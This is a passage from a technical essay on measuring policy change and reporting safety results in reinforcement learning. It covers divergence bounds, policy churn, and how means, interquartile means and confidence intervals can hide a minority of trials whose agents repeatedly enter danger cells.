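The maximum also includes cells that the agent no longer visits. An update from stored experience can swap two moves in a far corner, which makes the maximum divergence 1.76 even if the agent behaves exactly as before on its usual route.

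For deterministic policies, the divergence can be infinite. If the old policy never moves down in some cell and the new one always does, the formula divides by zero, whether the cell below is a danger cell or the goal. CVI keeps every probability above zero, so the divergence is finite, but it can still be very large. If the probability of a move rises from one in a million to nearly one, the divergence is about 13.8. Total variation avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

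Mixing also lowers the divergence. With a weight of 0.1 on the new policy, a change from 90/10 to 10/90 becomes a change from 90/10 to 82/18, and the divergence drops from 1.76 to 0.03. Zhu and Matsubara do not say whether their plot compares mixed or unmixed policies. If it compares mixed ones, a low value may equally reflect a small weight or an agent whose policy has settled.

### Averaging over visited states

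Averaging the divergence over visited states excludes changes in cells the agent doesn't reach. If the agent passes through eight cells and the policy changes in only one, with a divergence of 1.76, the average is 0.22. If the changed cell is off the route, the average is 0. But averaging also dilutes dangerous changes. If the probability of a dangerous action rises from 1% to 10% in one of the eight cells, the average is only 0.018.

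For years, the average was a convenient substitute without a theorem of its own. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, supplied one. If an update keeps the average divergence within a limit m, and the estimated gain isn't negative, the return falls by at most

√(2m) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is now the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state, positive or negative. With m = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, that is 53.7. In practice ε is usually well below 1 after a small update, but the bound remains very loose.

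Achiam and colleagues also derived a bound on danger. For an agent with a separate cost signal, they define a cost advantage, which measures how much an action adds to the expected future cost. Their algorithm, CPO, limits the estimated cost of the new policy to the budget d as well as limiting the average divergence. The true expected cost is then at most

d + √(2m) × γε_C / (1 − γ)²,

with ε_C defined like ε but for the cost. If every danger entry on the grid has a cost of 1 and the only change is the rise from 1% to 10%, then ε_C is 0.09, and with m = 0.01 the agent may exceed its budget by up to 4.8 discounted entries. This is too loose to reassure anyone, but it shows how divergence relates to danger. A small divergence limits how far the cost can rise above the estimate, and only the cost advantage indicates whether the estimate itself goes up or down.

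In SHAPO, Mani and colleagues left each existing algorithm's limit on divergence unchanged and still reduced the cost in many of their comparisons. The danger an agent encounters during learning therefore depends on more than how much its policy changes at each update.

### Policy churn

A simpler measure of change is *policy churn*, the share of states in which the greedy action changes after an update. Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the term in 2022 after finding that deep reinforcement learning agents change their policies far faster than experts thought. More than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states, and their median answer was 1,000. On Atari games, DoubleDQN took about one update, with an average churn of 9% per update, and R2D2, a quite different agent, averaged 6%.

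Over a full training run of about ten million updates, DoubleDQN changes its preferred action in a typical state about a million times. Most of these changes don't seem to improve anything. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at every update after the agent's performance had levelled off, arguably at the optimum.

Policies churn much less when learning uses tables. When Schaul and colleagues ran value iteration and policy iteration on small problems, the policy switched actions roughly once per state over the whole of learning. Churn on the scale seen in Atari seems to require both noisy updates and a neural network, in which every update can affect every state. CVI, SPI and CPP used tables on the grid, so their divergence is easier to interpret than a neural network's would be.

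Churn matters for safety because it makes an agent explore. DoubleDQN learned well on many games without random moves, apparently because its greedy policy changed so often. When it also had to act on a copy of its network that was updated only every 120,000 frames, its performance collapsed on most games. Setting the exploration rate to zero therefore does not necessarily stop an agent from trying dangerous actions. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn may favour actions the agent already rates almost as highly as the best one, which would help where some actions are deadly. They did not count dangerous actions to test this.

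Churn fails as a measure of danger in the same way as divergence. A rise from 1% to 10% in the chance of stepping into danger leaves the greedy action unchanged, so churn is 0. The swap between two safe moves changes the greedy action in one of the 25 cells, so churn is 4%.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) studies a related kind of churn, the change in a network's output for states outside the batch it has just learned from. It describes a cycle in which unintended changes to the value estimates alter the policy, and the altered policy then distorts later updates. PPO limits how far the policy moves in the states of the current batch, but in other states the policy can move past that limit undetected. An average divergence measured on the training batch can also miss these changes, so experimenters should measure it on states that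 the update did not use.

Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, penalises changes on a separate batch. It reduced churn and usually raised returns. With networks four times as wide as usual and ten million training steps, PPO's average return over six seeds rose from 3,014 to 4,917 for a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid. They measured returns, not accidents, so these results support reducing churn to improve learning, but whether it also makes learning safer is an open question.

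### Checking step size and convergence

Experimenters can use maximum divergence to check whether policy updates are as small as they intended. The mixing weight alone can't show this, because a large weight on a new policy that barely differs from the old one changes little. Zhu and colleagues recognised this problem in their pendulum experiment and plotted the probability of swinging right at every step of every iteration. Under both CPP and the version of SPI that estimated its weight from samples, the probability began near one third, since there were three actions. SPI's policy became sharply peaked from about the tenth iteration, while CPP's changed gradually. Maximum divergence reduces such a plot to one number per iteration, and an isolated spike in its curve marks an update worth inspecting.

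Maximum divergence can also indicate that an agent has converged. Its fall to zero on the grid is good evidence that SPI and CPP had stopped changing their policies, but not that the policies were good. The agent described earlier, which takes the same route through a danger cell in every episode, has a maximum divergence of zero. The agents of Young and Sutton that settled on the worst available policy would have produced the same flat line, as would an agent whose mixing weight is too small to let it learn.

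On a board of 25 cells, an experimenter can track danger directly, because the policy gives a probability for each of the eight moves that lead into it. After an update, the largest rise among these eight probabilities would be 0.09 for the harmful change in the table above and zero for the harmless swap. Before the agent acts under the new policy, the experimenter can also calculate the expected number of danger entries by weighting each probability by how often the agent visits the cell where the move starts, then adding the effect of slips.

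## What averaging over independent trials conceals

Published results usually describe many agents at once. In the running experiment, each algorithm learned from scratch 100 times, and its learning curve shows the mean of those trials. If the mean is 0.05 danger entries per iteration, then over 30 iterations there are 1.5 entries per trial, or 150 in all. Five agents may have entered danger once in every iteration while the other 95 never did, or every agent may have entered danger once or twice and then learned to avoid it. The mean is the same in both cases, but someone who plans to let a single robot learn on a factory floor needs to know which one occurred.

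### Two sets of trials with the same learning curve

Suppose that moves never slip and that every agent takes an 8-step route to the goal, either a safe one or one through a single danger cell. In each iteration, 95 trials return 0.2 and five return −0.8. The mean is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (−0.8) = 0.15,

and the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22. A plot with a band of one standard deviation on either side, like the one for CVI, SPI and CPP, would show a flat line at 0.15 and a band from about −0.07 to 0.37. The five bad trials lie far below the band, and its upper part covers returns that no agent can earn, since the best possible return is 0.2.

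The plot's line and band are also identical whether the same five agents enter danger in every iteration or a different five do each time.

As in this example, whenever trials fall into two tight groups of unequal size, a band of one standard deviation leaves out the smaller group entirely and extends past the larger one. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained the algorithm PPO 100 times to swing up a pendulum. About 30% of the runs failed and fell outside the band, and the mean curve matched no individual run. Tanaka and Mahmood also tested PPO and another algorithm, SAC, on 59 simulated robot tasks with 100 runs each. In about two thirds of the cases, the results departed significantly from the bell curve that a standard deviation summarizes well.

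The smaller group of agents can also perform better than the larger one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports on 1,000 DQN agents trained to drive a car out of a valley. Their mean return was about −425, but the typical agent's return was about −450 and a minority had returns of about −250.

The *interquartile mean*, a popular alternative to the mean, is worse for this purpose. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. In the example above it is exactly 0.2, the score of a perfectly safe agent, and it would still be 0.2 if 25 of the 100 agents walked into danger in every episode.

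The interquartile mean was designed to combine scores from many tasks, such as 26 Atari games, where a huge score on one game can dominate the mean, and to stay fairly stable with only a few runs per game. Used on a single task, it discards exactly the trials that matter for safety. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection with an example from a cliff grid, where a small subset of DQN agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. Dropping those agents as outliers would hide a real defect of the algorithm.

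When the groups are closer in size, the interquartile mean can be far from every run's score. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which trained agents to operate websites, found that on its hardest task about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The interquartile mean was 0.56. Readers can at least tell that something is odd from its 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0.19 to 0.81.

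Agarwal and colleagues also proposed a *performance profile*, which suits a split population much better. It shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceeded that score. In the example, the share would be 100% for scores below −0.8, drop to 95% at −0.8 because of the bad trials, and stay there until it falls to zero at 0.2.

### Following each trial through time

A performance profile for a single iteration still doesn't show whether the same five agents make up a given part of the distribution at every iteration or a different five do each time. To find out, the experimenter has to summarise each trial across its iterations before comparing trials.

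The order of these operations matters most for policy oscillation. Suppose that one trial's returns alternate 0.2, −0.8, 0.2, −0.8, while another's alternate −0.8, 0.2, −0.8, 0.2. Their average is −0.3 in every iteration, so the mean curve is flat. Yet over 30 iterations, the first agent's return drops by 1.0 fifteen times and the second agent's does so fourteen times. The largest drop in a mean curve cannot exceed the average of the trials' largest drops, and it can be much smaller. Zhu and Matsubara tested their oscillation values for significance, which requires a separate value for each trial, so their result probably avoids this problem. Readers could still miss oscillation if they look for it in the published mean curve.

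In the second of the two populations with 150 entries, the entries rotate through the trials in a fixed order, five at a time.

| | The same five trials enter every time | A different five enter each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean return in each iteration | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Largest drop in the mean curve | 0 | 0 |
| Trials with at least one entry | 5 | 100 |
| Most entries in one trial | 30 | 2 |
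| Standard deviation of entries per trial | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the trials' largest drops | 0 | 1 |

Even when calculated correctly, oscillation makes the wrong agents look better here, because the five that never learn have perfectly steady returns. The number of entries into the penalty region in each trial clearly distinguishes these five from the agents that learn.

Both patterns occur in practice, sometimes in the same experiment. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained agents on a 5×5 grid that represents a medical treatment. Visiting certain cells in the right order switches the patient to lasting recovery. The researchers ran each algorithm with 50 seeds and paused training at 501 checkpoints to test each agent on 50 episodes.

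Across 50 agents, Q-learning without memory of the cells visited triggered the recovery in an average of 42.2% of final test episodes, but few agents were close to that average. Sixteen triggered it in at most 15% of their episodes, by a smoothed measure, while half triggered it in most of theirs.

DQN agents that could see the last four steps triggered the recovery in an average of 65.9% of episodes. Most of the 50 agents had learned the task and then kept losing and regaining it. Over the last 20 checkpoints, 39 of them fell at least once from a success rate of at least 90% to one of 20% or less. The average alone can't distinguish this from a case where about a third of the agents never learned the task.

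In a second task, where the hidden switch causes lasting traffic congestion, the same kind of DQN agent triggered the switch in 41.3% of all final test episodes, but only 24% of the agents did so in most of their own episodes. Because these measures can differ, a paper should report both how often harm occurs and how many agents are harmful, as Corazza and colleagues did.

Tanaka and Mahmood suggest a simple plot for showing individual agents. They rank the runs by their average return over the whole of training, then highlight the complete learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with all other runs drawn faintly behind them. Each curve shows a single agent, so averaging doesn't smooth out its drops. In a 50-run example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, the median run's return varied considerably more from step to step than the mean return did.

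The 5th percentile is unreliable when danger is rare. With five bad trials in 100, the fifth-worst agent returned −0.8 and the sixth-worst 0.2, so the result depends on how the software calculates percentiles. With four bad trials, the highlighted curve would look safe. The faint background curves are worth keeping because they would still show the other agents. On a board with danger cells, it would also make sense to rank the trials by how often the agent entered those cells instead of by return.

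### Standard deviation, confidence interval and tolerance interval

Shaded bands look alike in print, but they can represent three quite different quantities. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* separates them carefully.

The *standard deviation* measures how much trials differ from one another. With more trials it settles at a fixed value, here 0.22.

A *confidence interval* for the mean measures how precisely the experiment has estimated the mean. The usual formula is

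mean ± t × (standard deviation) / √n,

where n is the number of trials and t is a multiplier that depends on n and on the chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence it is 4.30 with three trials, 2.26 with ten and close to 1.96 with a thousand. The interval shrinks towards zero as n grows, however much the agents differ.

A *tolerance interval* is a range that contains, with a stated confidence, the results of a stated share of all the agents the algorithm could produce. The experimenter takes an upper and a lower percentile of the observed trials and widens the range to allow for the limited number of trials. Unlike the usual confidence interval, this method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

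For a population in which 5% of trials return −0.8 and the rest 0.2, the three come out like this:

| | 100 trials | 10,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | −0.07 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.107 to 0.193 | 0.146 to 0.154 |
| Tolerance interval for 90% of trials | −0.8 to 0.2 | −0.8 to 0.2 |
| Tolerance interval for 70% of trials | 0.2 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.2 |

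No agent earned a return inside either confidence interval. A narrow confidence interval therefore does not mean that the agents behave consistently, although readers easily take it that way. Of the intervals in the table, only the tolerance interval for 90% of trials extends to the bad group's returns, and only because the experimenter chose a large enough share of trials to cover.

The limit on episode length also affects the spread. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* ran one algorithm on the car task with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the shorter limits made the agents look better and more alike. Zhu and Matsubara's limit of 20 steps has the same effect. An agent that wanders safely without finding the goal returns −2 under their limit, but would return −20 if episodes could last 200 steps.

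### How many trials a rare danger requires

All of these statistics describe the trials that the experimenter ran. If a dangerous outcome is rare, it may not be among them. When a share p of all possible trials is bad, the chance that n independent trials include none of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

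p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for large n.

| Trials, none of them bad | Chance of this if 5% of all trials are bad | Highest compatible rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 50 | 8% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | practically 0 | 1.0% |

An algorithm that produces a dangerous learner about 3% of the time could still complete a hundred trials without a danger entry.

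The same formula gives a bound on how often future trials would do worse than the worst one observed. With 59 trials, the chance that none comes from the worst 5% of the population is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The experimenter can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future trials would do worse than the worst one so far. This level of confidence requires at least 59 trials.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a real population of this kind. When DQN learned to cross a field with puddles, about 5% of runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs would include none of these bad runs about 60% of the time. In one such sample, several standard intervals failed to contain the true mean because the good runs alone made the mean look too high and the spread too small. On this task, about 20 runs were enough for reliable intervals, and about 30 for a good estimate of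 the mean.

A small sample can also contain a disproportionate number of failures. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) evaluated a learning program on the car task, where a run either succeeds with a return of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. An early sample of three seeds included two failures and averaged −178.6. With ten seeds, eight succeeded and the average was −144.9. If the true failure rate is 20%, about 10% of three-seed samples would contain two or more failures, so the early result was not extraordinary.

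The benchmark *CRAX* measured how quickly estimates improve with more seeds. It trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of its eight tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals. The half-width of the interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed the interval only slightly on most tasks, and the benchmark's main results use ten. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% of the mean on the two easiest navigation tasks and about 30% on the hardest tasks.

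This advice is useful for comparing mean scores, but not for detecting rare failures. An experimenter who stops at five seeds has a 77% chance of missing a failure that affects one agent in twenty. On the two *CRAX* tasks mentioned earlier, the first three seeds happened to agree, so the experimenters would have had no reason to continue based on those results. *CRAX* attributes the wide intervals on its hardest tasks to agents that occasionally fail to learn anything useful.

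Corazza and colleagues published suitable limits for their 50 seeds, using the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that still works when the observed share is 0% or 100%. If none of the 50 agents shows a behavior in most of its test episodes, the 95% interval for the chance that a new agent does so is 0 to 7.1%, and if all 50 show it, the interval is 92.9% to 100%. Even if none of the 50 agents were dangerous, the rate of dangerous agents could therefore still be about one in fourteen. The 7.1% limit is higher than the 5.8% in the table because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.

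Comparing two algorithms is harder still. Suppose that 5 of 100 agents trained with one algorithm enter danger in every episode, compared with 1 of 100 trained with another. Although the first rate is five times the second, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.21. Even if the second algorithm produced no such agents, the p-value would be 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. An experiment the size of Zhu and Matsubara's can detect a difference in mean return quite easily but still be too small to show which algorithm produces dangerous agents more often.

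### Why 3,000 episodes are not 3,000 trials

The 3,000 episodes in 100 trials of 30 iterations are not independent, because within a trial the agent begins each episode with the estimates it had at the end of the one before. An agent that has wrongly learned to prefer a route through danger will probably take it again. A clean record over 3,000 episodes therefore doesn't limit the rate of danger to 0.1%, as it would if the episodes were independent.

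In the split population, which is the extreme case, 150 of the 3,000 episodes (5%) include an entry. If an experimenter treats the episodes as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.2% to 5.8%. If the experimenter instead treats the shares from the 100 trials as the data, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 9.3%. The second interval is √30 times as wide because all 30 episodes in a trial had the same outcome, so they contain no more information than one episode.

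The dependence between episodes can also be negative. An agent that enters danger and learns from it is less likely to do so next time, as in the population where the entries rotate. Treating the episodes as independent would then make the interval too wide. An experimenter who calculates the interval from whole trials doesn't need to know which kind of dependence applies. Corazza and colleagues did this with 2,500 pooled test episodes, estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 50 agents with replacement from their 50 rather than drawing single episodes.

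Some of the difference between independent trials is luck, so it does not always mean that the agents learned different things. If every agent had the same 5% risk of entering the penalty region in every episode, independently, about 21 of 100 agents would finish 30 episodes with no entries, and one or two would have five or more. An agent with five entries may therefore be no worse than the rest, although one with 30 certainly is.

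*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) tested the same trained agents several times on a set of gridworld tasks to measure how much of the variance between seeds came from chance in the test. The share was 16% for agents with a memory and 37% for agents without one, because the agents without a memory had all learned nearly the same thing. Repeating the tests that decide whether an agent has acquired the task changed the result for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. On the 5×5 board, an experimenter can remove this chance variation by calculating each policy's expected number of danger entries.

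### Measuring the worst trials

Chan and colleagues proposed measures of stability within a run, including the drawdown, and two measures of differences between runs. *Dispersion across runs* is the interquartile range of the runs' performance, after smoothing out fast fluctuations within each run. *Risk across runs* is the CVaR of the runs' final performance, which is the mean final performance of the worst few runs.

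In the split population the dispersion is 0, because every trial in the middle half returns 0.2. The risk at the 5% level is −0.8. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an interquartile range cuts off the tails and present the risk measure as its complement. For safety during learning, it would be better to compute the risk measure from each trial's total danger entries instead of its final return. The worst 5% of trials then average 30 entries if the same five agents always enter, and 2 if the entries rotate among agents.

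Some researchers now use these measures outside robotics and games. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to defend simulated computer networks under several reward functions. They repeated the training 25 times for each setting, then tested every agent on 1,000 episodes and counted the compromised machines at each step. They recommend that researchers in this field report worst-case risk and consistency across runs as well as mean reward.

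In Bates and colleagues' simulated office network of 13 machines, agents rewarded only while no machine was compromised allowed 1.29 compromised machines on average, compared with 1.41 for agents trained on the simulator's standard reward. But in the worst 5% of test episodes, the agents with the simpler reward allowed more compromised machines, 3.11 compared with 2.02. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards of this type lead to lower-risk policies. This holds in their other simulator, but not in the office network.

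The other simulator provides a clear example of a split population. On a network of 50 machines, with the defender moving first, 24 of the 25 agents trained with one reward function kept every machine safe. The mean over all 25 agents was 0.81 compromised machines. If those 24 contributed nothing to the mean, the remaining agent must have allowed about 20 machines to be compromised.

The published risk measure for that reward function barely reflects this failure. With the defender moving first, the average over all network sizes was 0.61 compromised machines, and the figure for the worst 5% of episodes was only 0.63. This measure describes how badly a trained agent does in its worst episodes, apparently averaged over the 25 agents, rather than the chance of ending up with a bad agent. Chan and colleagues' risk across runs would have shown the failure clearly, as does the count of 24 out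 of 25 that Bates and colleagues report.

With only 25 runs, even the right measure rests on little data, because the worst 5% is one run and a quarter of the next.

### What the mean does well

The mean is still useful. If every danger entry costs the same to repair, a company that lets 100 robots learn independently pays for 150 entries in both populations, and the mean of 1.5 per robot is the number it needs for its budget. The theory behind CVI, SPI and CPP also concerns expected return, so a test of that theory has to estimate an average. Averaging also removes much of the noise caused by random slips. With 100 trials, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation between trials.

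Averaging also makes comparisons more sensitive. Corazza and colleagues gave each algorithm the same 50 seeds and averaged the 50 differences. This let them show that their algorithm's final return was within 0.3 points of that of a version that knew the hidden rule from the start. Both returns were about 84.

In one respect, the mean is less misleading than more robust statistics. Five bad agents lower it from 0.2 to 0.15 but do not change the median or the interquartile mean.

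Sometimes results vary widely across seeds without forming distinct groups. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach varying goals on an 8×8 grid, and their success rates ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 depending on the seed. The rates were spread over the whole range, so a few anomalous runs could not explain the variation. A mean and standard deviation describe such results fairly well, but readers can only tell this because the paper lists the results for individual seeds.

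For an experiment on danger during learning, the following would be worth publishing beside the mean:

- **Danger entries for each trial**, as a plot with one dot per trial. Five dots at 30 and 95 at 0 need no statistics to interpret.
- **The number of trials that went wrong**, with a definition of "wrong" chosen in advance and an interval for the rate. "0 of 100" should come with its upper limit of about 3%, or 3.7% with a two-sided Wilson interval.
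- **The mean of the worst 5% or 10% of trials**, along with the number of trials this includes.
- **Separate means for separate groups.** *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) gives a good model for runs that either take off or stall. For one method it reports that six of eight runs succeeded, that these six averaged 0.83, and that they ranged from 0.69 to 0.91.
- **Drops within each trial**, calculated before any averaging.

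Agarwal and colleagues released the results of all their runs and ask other researchers to do the same, so that others can analyse them later. The files can be unwieldy for large problems, but for the 5×5 grid, three algorithms with 100 trials of 30 episodes make only 9,000 rows, one per episode. If each row gave the return, the number of steps and the number of danger entries, readers could check in a spreadsheet whether any extra entries by CVI came from all of its agents or from a few.
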